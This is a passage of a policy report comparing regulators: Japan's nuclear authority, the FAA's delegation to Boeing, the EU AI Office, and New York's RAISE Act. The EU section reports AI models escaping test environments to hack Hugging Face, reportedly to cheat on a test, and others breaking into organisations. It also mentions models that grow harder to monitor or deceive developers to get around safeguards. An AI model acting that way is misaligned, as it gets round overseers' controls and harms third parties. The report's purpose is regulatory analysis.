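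Electricity prices rose by different amounts across Japan after the accident, by as much as 38% in places, because some regions had depended on nuclear power more than others. The economists used these differences to test whether cold weather became deadlier where and when electricity cost more. They could not simply compare deaths before and after the accident, since much else had changed. Their data came from 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population.

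They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014. They compared this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and concluded that ending nuclear production had killed more people than the accident. The difference between the two figures is too small to mean much alone, but the first covers only 21 cities, so the national total was probably well above 1,280. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), also says that higher prices increased deaths in cold weather but leaves out the comparison.

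The method is sensible, though it has to separate the effect of prices from the effect of the government's power-saving campaigns, in which officials asked some regions to save more than others. If people turned down the heating because officials had asked them to, some of these deaths were due to the campaigns. Those deaths would still be a result of the shutdown, because the government ran the campaigns in response to the loss of nuclear power.

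### Was it an overcorrection?

The NRA was not responsible for most of these deaths. The reactors had all stopped before it existed, some at the government's request and others after they shut for routine maintenance and did not get permission to restart. Companies could not apply to restart reactors under the new standards until July 2013, 18 months before the end of the study period. Even a fast regulator would have needed much of that time for its first reviews.

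Several parties share responsibility for the later delays. The NRA's approval does not guarantee a restart, because companies also seek the consent of local leaders. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa passed its review in 2017, but the security ban then delayed it by more than two years. The industry minister asked the local governor for consent in March 2024, and the governor gave it in November 2025 (Qazinform's *Japan confirms date for first nuclear reactor restart since Fukushima*). Courts have also intervened. In 2016 a court halted the Takahama 3 reactor weeks after it had restarted with the NRA's approval, and Tomari's owner is appealing against an injunction from a case that began in 2011.

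The NRA bears more responsibility for the delay at Tomari. The plant's owner plans to cut household electricity bills by 11% once the reactor is running, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026). A review as quick as Sendai's might have brought that saving years earlier, although the injunction and the unfinished seawall could still have delayed it. Nobody has estimated how many deaths such delays caused after 2014.

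Any verdict on the shutdown also depends on how many accidents it prevented. The economists did not estimate this, but their figures allow a rough test. The 1,280 deaths come to about 320 a year, so to prevent as many deaths as it caused, the shutdown would have had to avert an evacuation as deadly as Fukushima's about once every four years. Japan had one such accident in more than four decades of running reactors, so the risk was almost certainly lower than that.

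Accidents also do harm besides killing people, however. The Fukushima accident drove about 160,000 people from their homes, and it could have been much worse. In March 2011 a government adviser drew up a scenario in which people as far as 250 km away, including in Tokyo, might have had to leave. A small chance of such a disaster could justify expensive precautions, but not treating every reactor alike, since some sites were much less exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis than others.

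The effect of strict regulation on public trust is harder to value. The IAEA's reviewers thought the NRA's strict and open reviews were helping to restore trust. But in a 2025 survey by the prefecture that hosts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 60% of residents said the conditions for a restart had not been met, and nearly 70% were worried about TEPCO running the plant (Dawn's *Japan prepares to restart world's biggest nuclear plant, 15 years after Fukushima*). This is a modest result after 13 years of strict regulation, although some of the distrust is clearly of TEPCO rather than the NRA. The better argument for strictness is that local leaders and judges could block restarts, so Japan might have restarted fewer reactors under a more lenient regulator.

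The government tried a quicker route once, when it restarted two reactors at the Ohi plant after a shorter safety check in July 2012, two months before the NRA opened. The NRA later examined the reactors against its draft standards and let them run until their scheduled maintenance in September 2013. Similar interim checks could have kept more of the safer plants running during the full reviews, and might have avoided many of the deaths from cold. But tens of thousands of people protested in Tokyo against the Ohi restart, because the officials vouching for the plant came from the regulator that had failed at Fukushima.

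## The US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing: supervision delegated to the company

Chubu Electric misled a regulator that relied on data the company had selected. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on companies even more heavily. It uses delegated oversight, in which company employees or private auditors carry out checks on a regulator's behalf. Aircraft makers' staff decide whether much of a new design meets FAA rules, and Boeing employees did most of this work on the 737 MAX. Two MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then took some of the work back. It tightened supervision again after a panel blew out of a MAX in January 2024, and began loosening it in 2025.

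### Why the FAA delegates, and how

The FAA has to approve every new US aircraft design, and it has delegated part of that work for more than half a century because it has too few specialists. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* puts the number of certification engineers at the agency at roughly 400 and the number of engineers at Boeing at 40,000 or more. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft better because they designed it.

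The current system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005. Before then, the FAA appointed individual engineers, each of whom dealt with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, the FAA authorises a company, which appoints and manages its own unit of designees. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they do certification work.

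Boeing first writes certification plans, which set out how it will show that each part of an aircraft complies with the rules. The FAA decides which plans and findings to handle itself. Boeing's engineers run the tests and analyses, and if the FAA has delegated the finding, a member of the unit decides whether the results satisfy the rule. The FAA reviews the unit's work according to risk and issues the type certificate, which approves the design. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA can let the company issue.

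The FAA is meant to delegate the certification of routine, well-understood items and handle anything new or critical to safety itself. In practice, it delegates nearly everything. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

ODA also put Boeing managers between the designees and the FAA, partly so that the agency's specialists would get fewer questions. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The threat was probably weaker than the engineer suggested, because the FAA rarely removed anyone and once took more than three years to do it. But under the old system, designees dealt directly with the agency.

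### The flight-control software on the 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor data were wrong, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

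*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the most detailed account of how the FAA came to approve this. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it delegated approval of one to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other because some information needed correcting, and in the same response let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft that March.

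Boeing had meanwhile made MCAS much more powerful. The original version worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. On 30 March 2016, managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move it by 2.5 degrees. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who approved this did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did.

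Boeing says it told the FAA about the redesign many times, and the agency's test pilots knew about it because it affected their flights. But Boeing did not update the certification plans. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing and the group responsible for pilot training learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

Boeing's designees knew more about the risks of MCAS than the FAA did. In December 2015, one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, almost three years before that flaw contributed to the first crash. Colleagues dismissed the concern, and it never reached the FAA. Several designees also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". They did not tell the FAA about the test, because no rule required them to.

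This case supports delegation in one way and counts against it in another. A company engineer spotted the fatal weakness, which an outsider with less knowledge of the design might have missed. But Boeing had strong reasons to play MCAS down, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more pilot training. In 2013 its staff planned to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a designee approved the plan.

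### What the investigations concluded

The FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or about one for every 60 designees. Only six of the engineers were senior. The reviewers thought some of the engineers might have lacked the technical insight to judge compliance because they had not been involved in the work. They believed that if the FAA's specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have examined it separately and discovered that the stabiliser could overpower the controls pilots use to raise the nose.

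The same review found signs of undue pressure on designees. Boeing already had evidence of this from its own 2016 survey, in which 39% of the designees who replied perceived such pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Department of Transportation OIG, the internal watchdog of the FAA's parent department, concluded in 2021 that Boeing's ODA structure did not make designees independent enough. It also found that the FAA had still not adopted risk-based oversight of them. A 2015 audit had noted that the FAA's findings were often about minor matters such as paperwork errors.

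The Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process (2020), a panel appointed by the transportation secretary, defended the system in its *Official Report*. According to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*, it found that the FAA had followed its process and that delegation was not broken, though it wanted better staffing and guidance. The House committee replied, in effect, that a process is defective if an aircraft model can pass it and then crash twice in five months. The House committee's argument is better because the purpose of certification is to ensure that aircraft are safe.

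However, it might not have been enough for the FAA to keep the MCAS analyses in-house. After the first crash, the agency concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from Boeing's safety assessment. The FAA had also singled out the lithium batteries on Boeing's 787 as a danger and set nine special conditions for them in 2007, but it had to ground the aircraft in 2013 after two battery incidents. Accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed this omission in its review.

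### The 2020 reform law

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and how that system might fail. The FAA must approve each new member of a manufacturer's ODA unit. Before delegating a safety assessment, the agency must check its assumptions about how people will react, such as how quickly a pilot would respond to a fault. The law also allows larger fines for manufacturers that pressure designees, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

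These rules closely match the MCAS failures, but they could not quickly change how designees felt about their employer. The FAA told Boeing in an August 2021 letter, reported by World of Aviation, that 35% of the employees it had interviewed raised concerns about the unit's authority. An expert panel later found that designees were unsure of their mandate and feared retaliation (AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*).

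The FAA also did more of the work itself. When it cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it had retained responsibility for finding whether the redesigned MCAS complied with its rules, according to HSToday. The agency certified the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, and its staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilot alerts, according to an FAA (2026) statement. The MAX 7 review took almost a decade, although some of that time went on design changes, including a new engine anti-ice system. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reported the approval of the larger MAX 10 in October.

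### The door plug and the production cap

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air. Nobody died. The panel, known as a door plug, was missing the four bolts that should have held it in place.

The FAA's own inspectors had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX since November 2019, including this one, so delegated certificates were not to blame. But inspectors issue the certificate at the very end of production, when the interior already hides parts such as these bolts. Taking over the most visible check had therefore not brought the FAA much closer to the work that caused the defect.

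This time the FAA sent more inspectors into the factories to watch production. It also spent six weeks auditing Boeing and its main fuselage supplier, and found repeated failures to follow quality-control requirements. It limited Boeing to producing 38 MAX aircraft a month. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* describes the aim as making Boeing put safety and quality ahead of speed.

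A production cap has some advantages over a fine. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of FAA cases about quality and compliance, a trivial sum for a company whose gross profit reached nearly $20 billion in 2018. A cap costs a company more the longer its problems last, and the regulator can relax it in steps. The cap also removes some of the pressure to rush production. The FAA did not have to estimate the probability of a crash to impose one, whereas the US nuclear regulator estimates the chance of core damage.

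But a cap does not fix anything by itself, and it has no direct effect while a company produces less than the limit. Boeing built fewer than 38 aircraft a month for much of 2024, partly because of a strike. The inspectors and the audit therefore probably mattered more at first, and the cap mattered more once Boeing wanted to speed up.

| Date | FAA decision | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Takes over airworthiness certificates for the MAX | Boeing must show that its quality controls work |
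| February 2022 | Takes them over for the 787 | Production defects |
| January 2024 | Caps MAX production at 38 a month | Door-plug failure |
| September 2025 | Lets Boeing issue certificates in alternate weeks | FAA inspectors issue them in the other weeks |
| October 2025 | Allows 42 a month | Review of production lines |
| May 2026 | Allows 47 a month | Boeing's trial at that rate, then a final FAA review |
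| July 2026 | Lets Boeing issue all certificates | Comparable findings by Boeing and FAA inspectors |

News reports disagree about whether the October decision lifted the cap or raised it. AviationPros says the FAA lifted it, while The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* says output was still capped at 42 a month in May. Either way, Boeing went through another FAA review before moving to 47. Its chief executive has said it will leave about six months between increases. He also said that with its current safety and quality processes, its Renton factory cannot reach 57, a rate the company once hoped for.

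Alternating weeks was a good idea because it let the FAA compare Boeing's inspectors with its own on the same production lines. The two groups' findings were comparable over eight months, according to an FAA (2026) announcement. This is much better evidence than the agency had in August 2023, when officials first tried to let Boeing issue certificates again. The Transportation Department's inspector general found no objective criteria behind that attempt, according to View from the Wing. The case for the 787 rested on three inspections, and problems found in 737 inspections were increasing.

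The comparison still has limits. The announcement gives no figures and does not say how large a difference would have kept the certificates with the FAA. Similar findings could also mean that both groups missed the same hidden defects, as an FAA inspector did on the Alaska Airlines aircraft. The agency's best argument for the July decision is that its inspectors can now spend more time earlier in production, where they are more likely to catch such mistakes. That depends on the inspectors staying in the factories, which the FAA says they will.

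An AI regulator could copy the cap by limiting how many customers may use a new model and raising the limit as evidence accumulates. This limit would give less protection than the cap does in aviation. Halving the number of aircraft roughly halves the number of flights that can go wrong, but a single user might be enough to cause a catastrophe with an AI model.

### What the regulator has to keep

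Defenders of delegation can cite the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018 while operating more than 10 million flights a year. This is good evidence that the aviation system as a whole was safe. It is weaker evidence for ODA, because many of the aircraft in service were certified before ODA existed, and because airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers also contributed to the record.

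The staffing argument is stronger. The FAA could not realistically hire enough engineers to repeat all of Boeing's work, and most of that work is routine. But the shortage also makes delegation hard to control. Engineers learn a design by working on it, so each task the FAA delegates leaves its staff slightly less able to judge the next one. In a 2019–2020 FAA survey, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons", and 54% of the certification staff who replied thought the agency delegated inappropriately. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so, but the joint review reached a similar conclusion about the engineers overseeing Boeing.

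Delegation can work if the regulator itself decides what to delegate and has people who understand the product well enough to make that decision. They need to revisit it whenever the design changes, because a minor feature can become dangerous, as MCAS did after the FAA first heard of it. The regulator's own specialists should examine anything new that could cause a catastrophe, along with the assumptions behind the company's tests. They should also repeat some of the routine work to check the delegates and keep up their own skills.

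Delegates also need to be able to raise concerns directly with the regulator, which should have the final say over appointing and dismissing them. The designee who asked about the sensor in 2015 could have done more good with a direct contact at the FAA than with another layer of Boeing management.

An AI regulator will depend on developers' staff for much of its testing, for the same reasons as the FAA. It could let them run established tests, but it should choose the tests, be able to run the most important ones itself, and decide whether the results are good enough. It would need the expertise to do this even if private auditors replaced the developers' staff, because it would still have to judge the auditors' work.

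## The EU AI Office: a small unit with binding powers over frontier AI developers

The EU's AI Office has strong powers but few staff, much like the FAA, which could refuse to approve any Boeing aircraft but had too few engineers to check most of Boeing's work. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to the most advanced AI models, order safeguards and take a model off the European market. Technical institutes elsewhere, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models only with the developer's agreement. But the AI Office unit that supervises the most advanced models had 38 staff when the powers began, and by early December the Commission had publicly used only one of its formal powers, the request for information.

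### What developers must do

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers have had legal duties since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Every developer must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It must also tell companies that build on a model what the model can and cannot do.

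Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", have further duties. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), they must test these models, including by looking for weaknesses and ways to misuse them, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the risks.

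Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, so supervision can begin before release. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the Commission's powers over models on the market before August 2025 will not start until August 2027.

None of these duties states how much risk is acceptable, so the AI Office's staff have to judge case by case whether a developer has done enough.

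### The powers, from mildest to most severe

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers designed to be used in escalating order: requesting information, evaluating a model and ordering measures. Informal discussions come before them, and fines back them up.

| Power | What it allows | Legal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Informal discussion of a developer's practices | None, but the developer does not have to take part |
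| Request for information | Documents and answers by a deadline | The Commission needs them to check compliance |
| Evaluation | Tests by officials or outside experts, with access to the model | The information received is not enough to judge compliance, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Order to comply or add safeguards | Specific changes to the model or the developer's practices | A breach, or an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated" concern about systemic risk |
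| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Limits on the model's availability in the EU, or its removal | A breach or a serious systemic risk, in extreme cases |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach |

The Office can evaluate a model for systemic risk without suspecting a breach. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. One likely trigger is a formal alert from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Office.

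The evaluation power goes well beyond what the FAA used on the 737 MAX. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer switch off logs that would record their activity, which should make it harder for the developer to learn the tests and prepare a model to pass them. When appointing outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in the previous 12 months.

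The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. It could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had broken no rule, but the duty to reduce risks is broad enough that the Commission could probably allege a breach.

If a developer offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can also settle the case by making them legally binding and taking no further action.

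The Office has weaker access to people than to models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, officials can inspect premises and interview people when they investigate certain AI systems, such as a chatbot a developer has built on its own model. The article describes no such powers for investigations of the models themselves. Officials investigating internal testing may therefore have to rely on written answers.

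Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would cost Alphabet, Google's parent company, more than €9 billion. Developers can also be fined up to 3% for ignoring a request for information or obstructing an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber big fines in the first year. He told Help Net Security (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026) that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

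### The code of practice and informal contact

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. One of its three chapters covers safety and security and applies only to the most advanced models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

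The Commission's guidelines promise more trust to companies that sign the code of practice, while other developers can expect more requests for information from the Office and have to answer in more detail. Some difference is justified, because officials can check whether a signatory did what it promised, but with Meta, which has not signed, they first have to establish what it does instead.

However, trusting a company is a poor reason to supervise it less closely, as the FSA learned with RBS. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code before their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, and the Office still sent both companies formal requests for information.

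For the first year the Office had to rely on cooperation. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, recalls the approach as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The limits became clear in May 2026, when the Commission was discussing access to models with OpenAI and Anthropic but could not insist on it until August. OpenAI had offered access, but a spokesperson said talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to the US news site KFGO. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic later offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

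The Office still prefers to start with dialogue. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. This resembles the enforcement pyramid in *Responsive Regulation*.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, less than two weeks before the powers began, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did this to cheat on the test. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reports that the models generated more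 than 700 agents that worked together on the attack.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A testing partner had misconfigured the environment, so the models had real internet access when they should have been in a simulation. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that the attacks used fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

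Both companies told the Commission about these incidents before telling the public, according to officials quoted in a report on the Euronext site. But developers' reports have not given the Office complete information. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

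A duty to report incidents cannot solve that problem, because a company can only report what it has noticed. The Office therefore needs to know how developers monitor their models, and it asked about this in its first requests. It has also opened a channel for developers' employees and contractors to report concerns anonymously, an option that could have helped Boeing's designees.

### From questions to a likely investigation

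The Commission's known steps since August have all involved gathering information:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 August 2026 | Sends its first formal requests, on safety and on copyright and training data |
| Mid-October | Confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic have received requests |
| 6 November | Sends both companies more questions about the incidents |
| 24 November | Receives their replies |
| December or January | Plans to open formal proceedings against both, according to press reports |

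The first information requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Mätzler's date for them, 24 August, is more likely than Mondaq's, 29 August, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on them on 26 August. The questions about copyright and training data were for companies that had not published training summaries or joined the informal dialogues. Developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release.

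The Office escalated because it thought the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission's November questions covered how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. They also covered reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

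Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported the planned proceedings on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

This pace is normal for the Commission. It opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of the rules taking effect, and it imposed no fines in the first year. But if the proceedings start in January, they will begin almost six months after the Hugging Face breach, which is only a little less time than Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent on their unfinished memorandum.

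The Commission can evaluate a model before opening formal proceedings. By November it had good reason to, since Virkkunen was saying that she still lacked an overall view after the companies' first replies. One obstacle may have been a lack of facilities, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was still building the secure environments it needs to test models itself.

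It is also unclear whether the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market (quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On the official's reading, the regulator could act only after the safeguards had failed.

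Bloomberg's sources suggest a better argument, that the incidents could show the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that arise from the models' development. If the Commission relies on that duty, it can ask whether a test environment is secure before anything escapes. But the Act exempts some research, so the companies could challenge this argument in court.

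### Thirty-eight people

A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Press reports that month put the safety team at 36 or 37, and Virkkunen had told the European Parliament in June that it had more than 40, but these differences are too small to matter.

The unit is very small for its job. If it divided 38 people equally among ten developers, each developer would get fewer than four, far below the New York Fed's teams for the largest financial firms. The shortfall is larger than this comparison suggests, because the unit's staff also have to develop methods that bank supervisors already had.

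Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. This is an advocate's estimate and covers more work than the safety unit does, but the unit and the compliance team together have fewer than half that many staff. The Commission has asked for 38 more people for the whole Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The Croatian news site tportal, drawing on Politico, reports that Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole Office, filled in until the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse in January 2026. He is an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. During the vacancy, the Office was preparing the code and hiring the people who would enforce it. It has struggled to recruit because AI companies pay much more.

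With so few people, each investigation takes staff away from supervising other developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the powers, wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible, and it would help if the 34 compliance staff could handle most of the copyright questions. But investigating the two companies with the best-known incidents could easily take up most of the safety unit's time. A baseline programme for every major developer would prevent this.

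### Headlines and priorities

Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said the Commission should resist putting all its supervisory resources into cybersecurity and loss of control, even though the breach made them the obvious priorities. In an interview quoted by the Swedish business site Dagens PS, she said the Commission should not choose what to supervise based on headlines.

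She is right about headlines, which helped to distract the FSA's Board from the soundness of banks. A breach is also stronger evidence about some risks than others. The Hugging Face case is strong evidence that OpenAI's test environment was inadequate, but weak evidence about whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Touzet suggested starting with cyber risks, but also warned against ignoring biological ones just because no visible accident has happened.

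The Office should give most of its attention to the risks that could do the most harm, whether or not they have been in the news, rather than divide its effort evenly across every risk in the Act. Other authorities and courts can deal with copyright, for example, but few have the power to examine a frontier model for catastrophic risks. In October Virkkunen said that current risks were mainly in cybersecurity, but that models might later help people develop biological weapons (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The Office needs to build expertise in biology before an incident if it is to help prevent one.

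### Objections from Washington and the industry

Most of the leading developers are American, so close supervision by the EU also causes a diplomatic problem. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), he has also called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", and his administration opposes international regulation because it thinks this would hold back innovation. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, fears that Washington will treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on US commercial interests.

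The charge of bias is weak so far. The first requests also went to companies in Europe and Asia, including Chinese ones, and Virkkunen says several US states are investigating too. The objection that supervision hinders innovation is more serious, because strict reviews could delay useful models in Europe or persuade a developer not to offer them there. But the Commission has only asked questions, so there is no evidence yet of how its supervision affects innovation.

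Developers' objections have mostly concerned the limits of the law. When Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI has been friendlier and says it will keep working closely with the EU institutions.

In November three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with the full range of the Commission's powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The second demand is more useful, because the Commission would need reliable evidence to defend a severe measure in court or against pressure from Washington.

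The Commission would also benefit politically from publishing in advance how it would respond to each kind of incident, as the NRC does. This would make it harder for American companies to claim that the Commission had singled them out, and for officials to delay a decision because of a threat from Washington.

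## New York's AI office and US plans for auditors and an industry-funded body

The EU AI Office has few staff, but it can make a developer hand over a model for testing. New York's new AI office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will also be small, and its founding law doesn't give it that power. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT will start administering the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 1 January 2027. California and Illinois have passed similar laws. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would work with outside auditors.

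### What developers must tell New York

The Act's final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Act would miss a developer that reached the same capabilities with fewer operations.

Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One example is a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

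DIGIT receives three kinds of document directly:

| Document | Timing |
|---|---|
| Disclosure statement naming the developer's offices, main owners and contacts | Every two years, or after a material change |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 72 hours |

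A large developer must file the disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement is not a licence, because the Act gives DIGIT no grounds for refusing a statement.

The quarterly summaries will be the office's only regular source of information from inside a developer, and they may be out of date when they arrive. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the department wants them within 30 days of the end of each quarter. A developer that finishes an assessment in early January could therefore wait until the end of April to report it to DIGIT, and by then the developer may be using a newer model.

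The duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk. If a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards, the developer must report it only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. If a model hacks another company, as in the Hugging Face breach, and nobody is hurt, the developer could argue that it has nothing to report.

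### No power to inspect or test

DIGIT will hardly be a supervisor by Wills's definition. The Act does not let it enter a developer's offices, interview its staff, demand the full assessment behind a summary, test a model or delay a release. Each large developer must name a contact to receive the office's questions, but the Act sets no penalty for not answering them. The department has much stronger powers over banks, but the Act does not extend those powers to AI developers.

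The office could obtain more information by making rules. The Act allows it to consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as more detail after an incident, and it could probably use this power to require fuller risk assessments from every developer. But making a rule is a slow way to question one company that worries officials. A court might also reject a rule that created inspections, since the Act refers only to reporting and publication.

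The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than the final law. It required an annual independent audit and gave state officials access to unredacted safety protocols, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Her objection is a good reason to define the audit more carefully, but it does little to justify dropping the state's access to documents that developers must still keep for five years.

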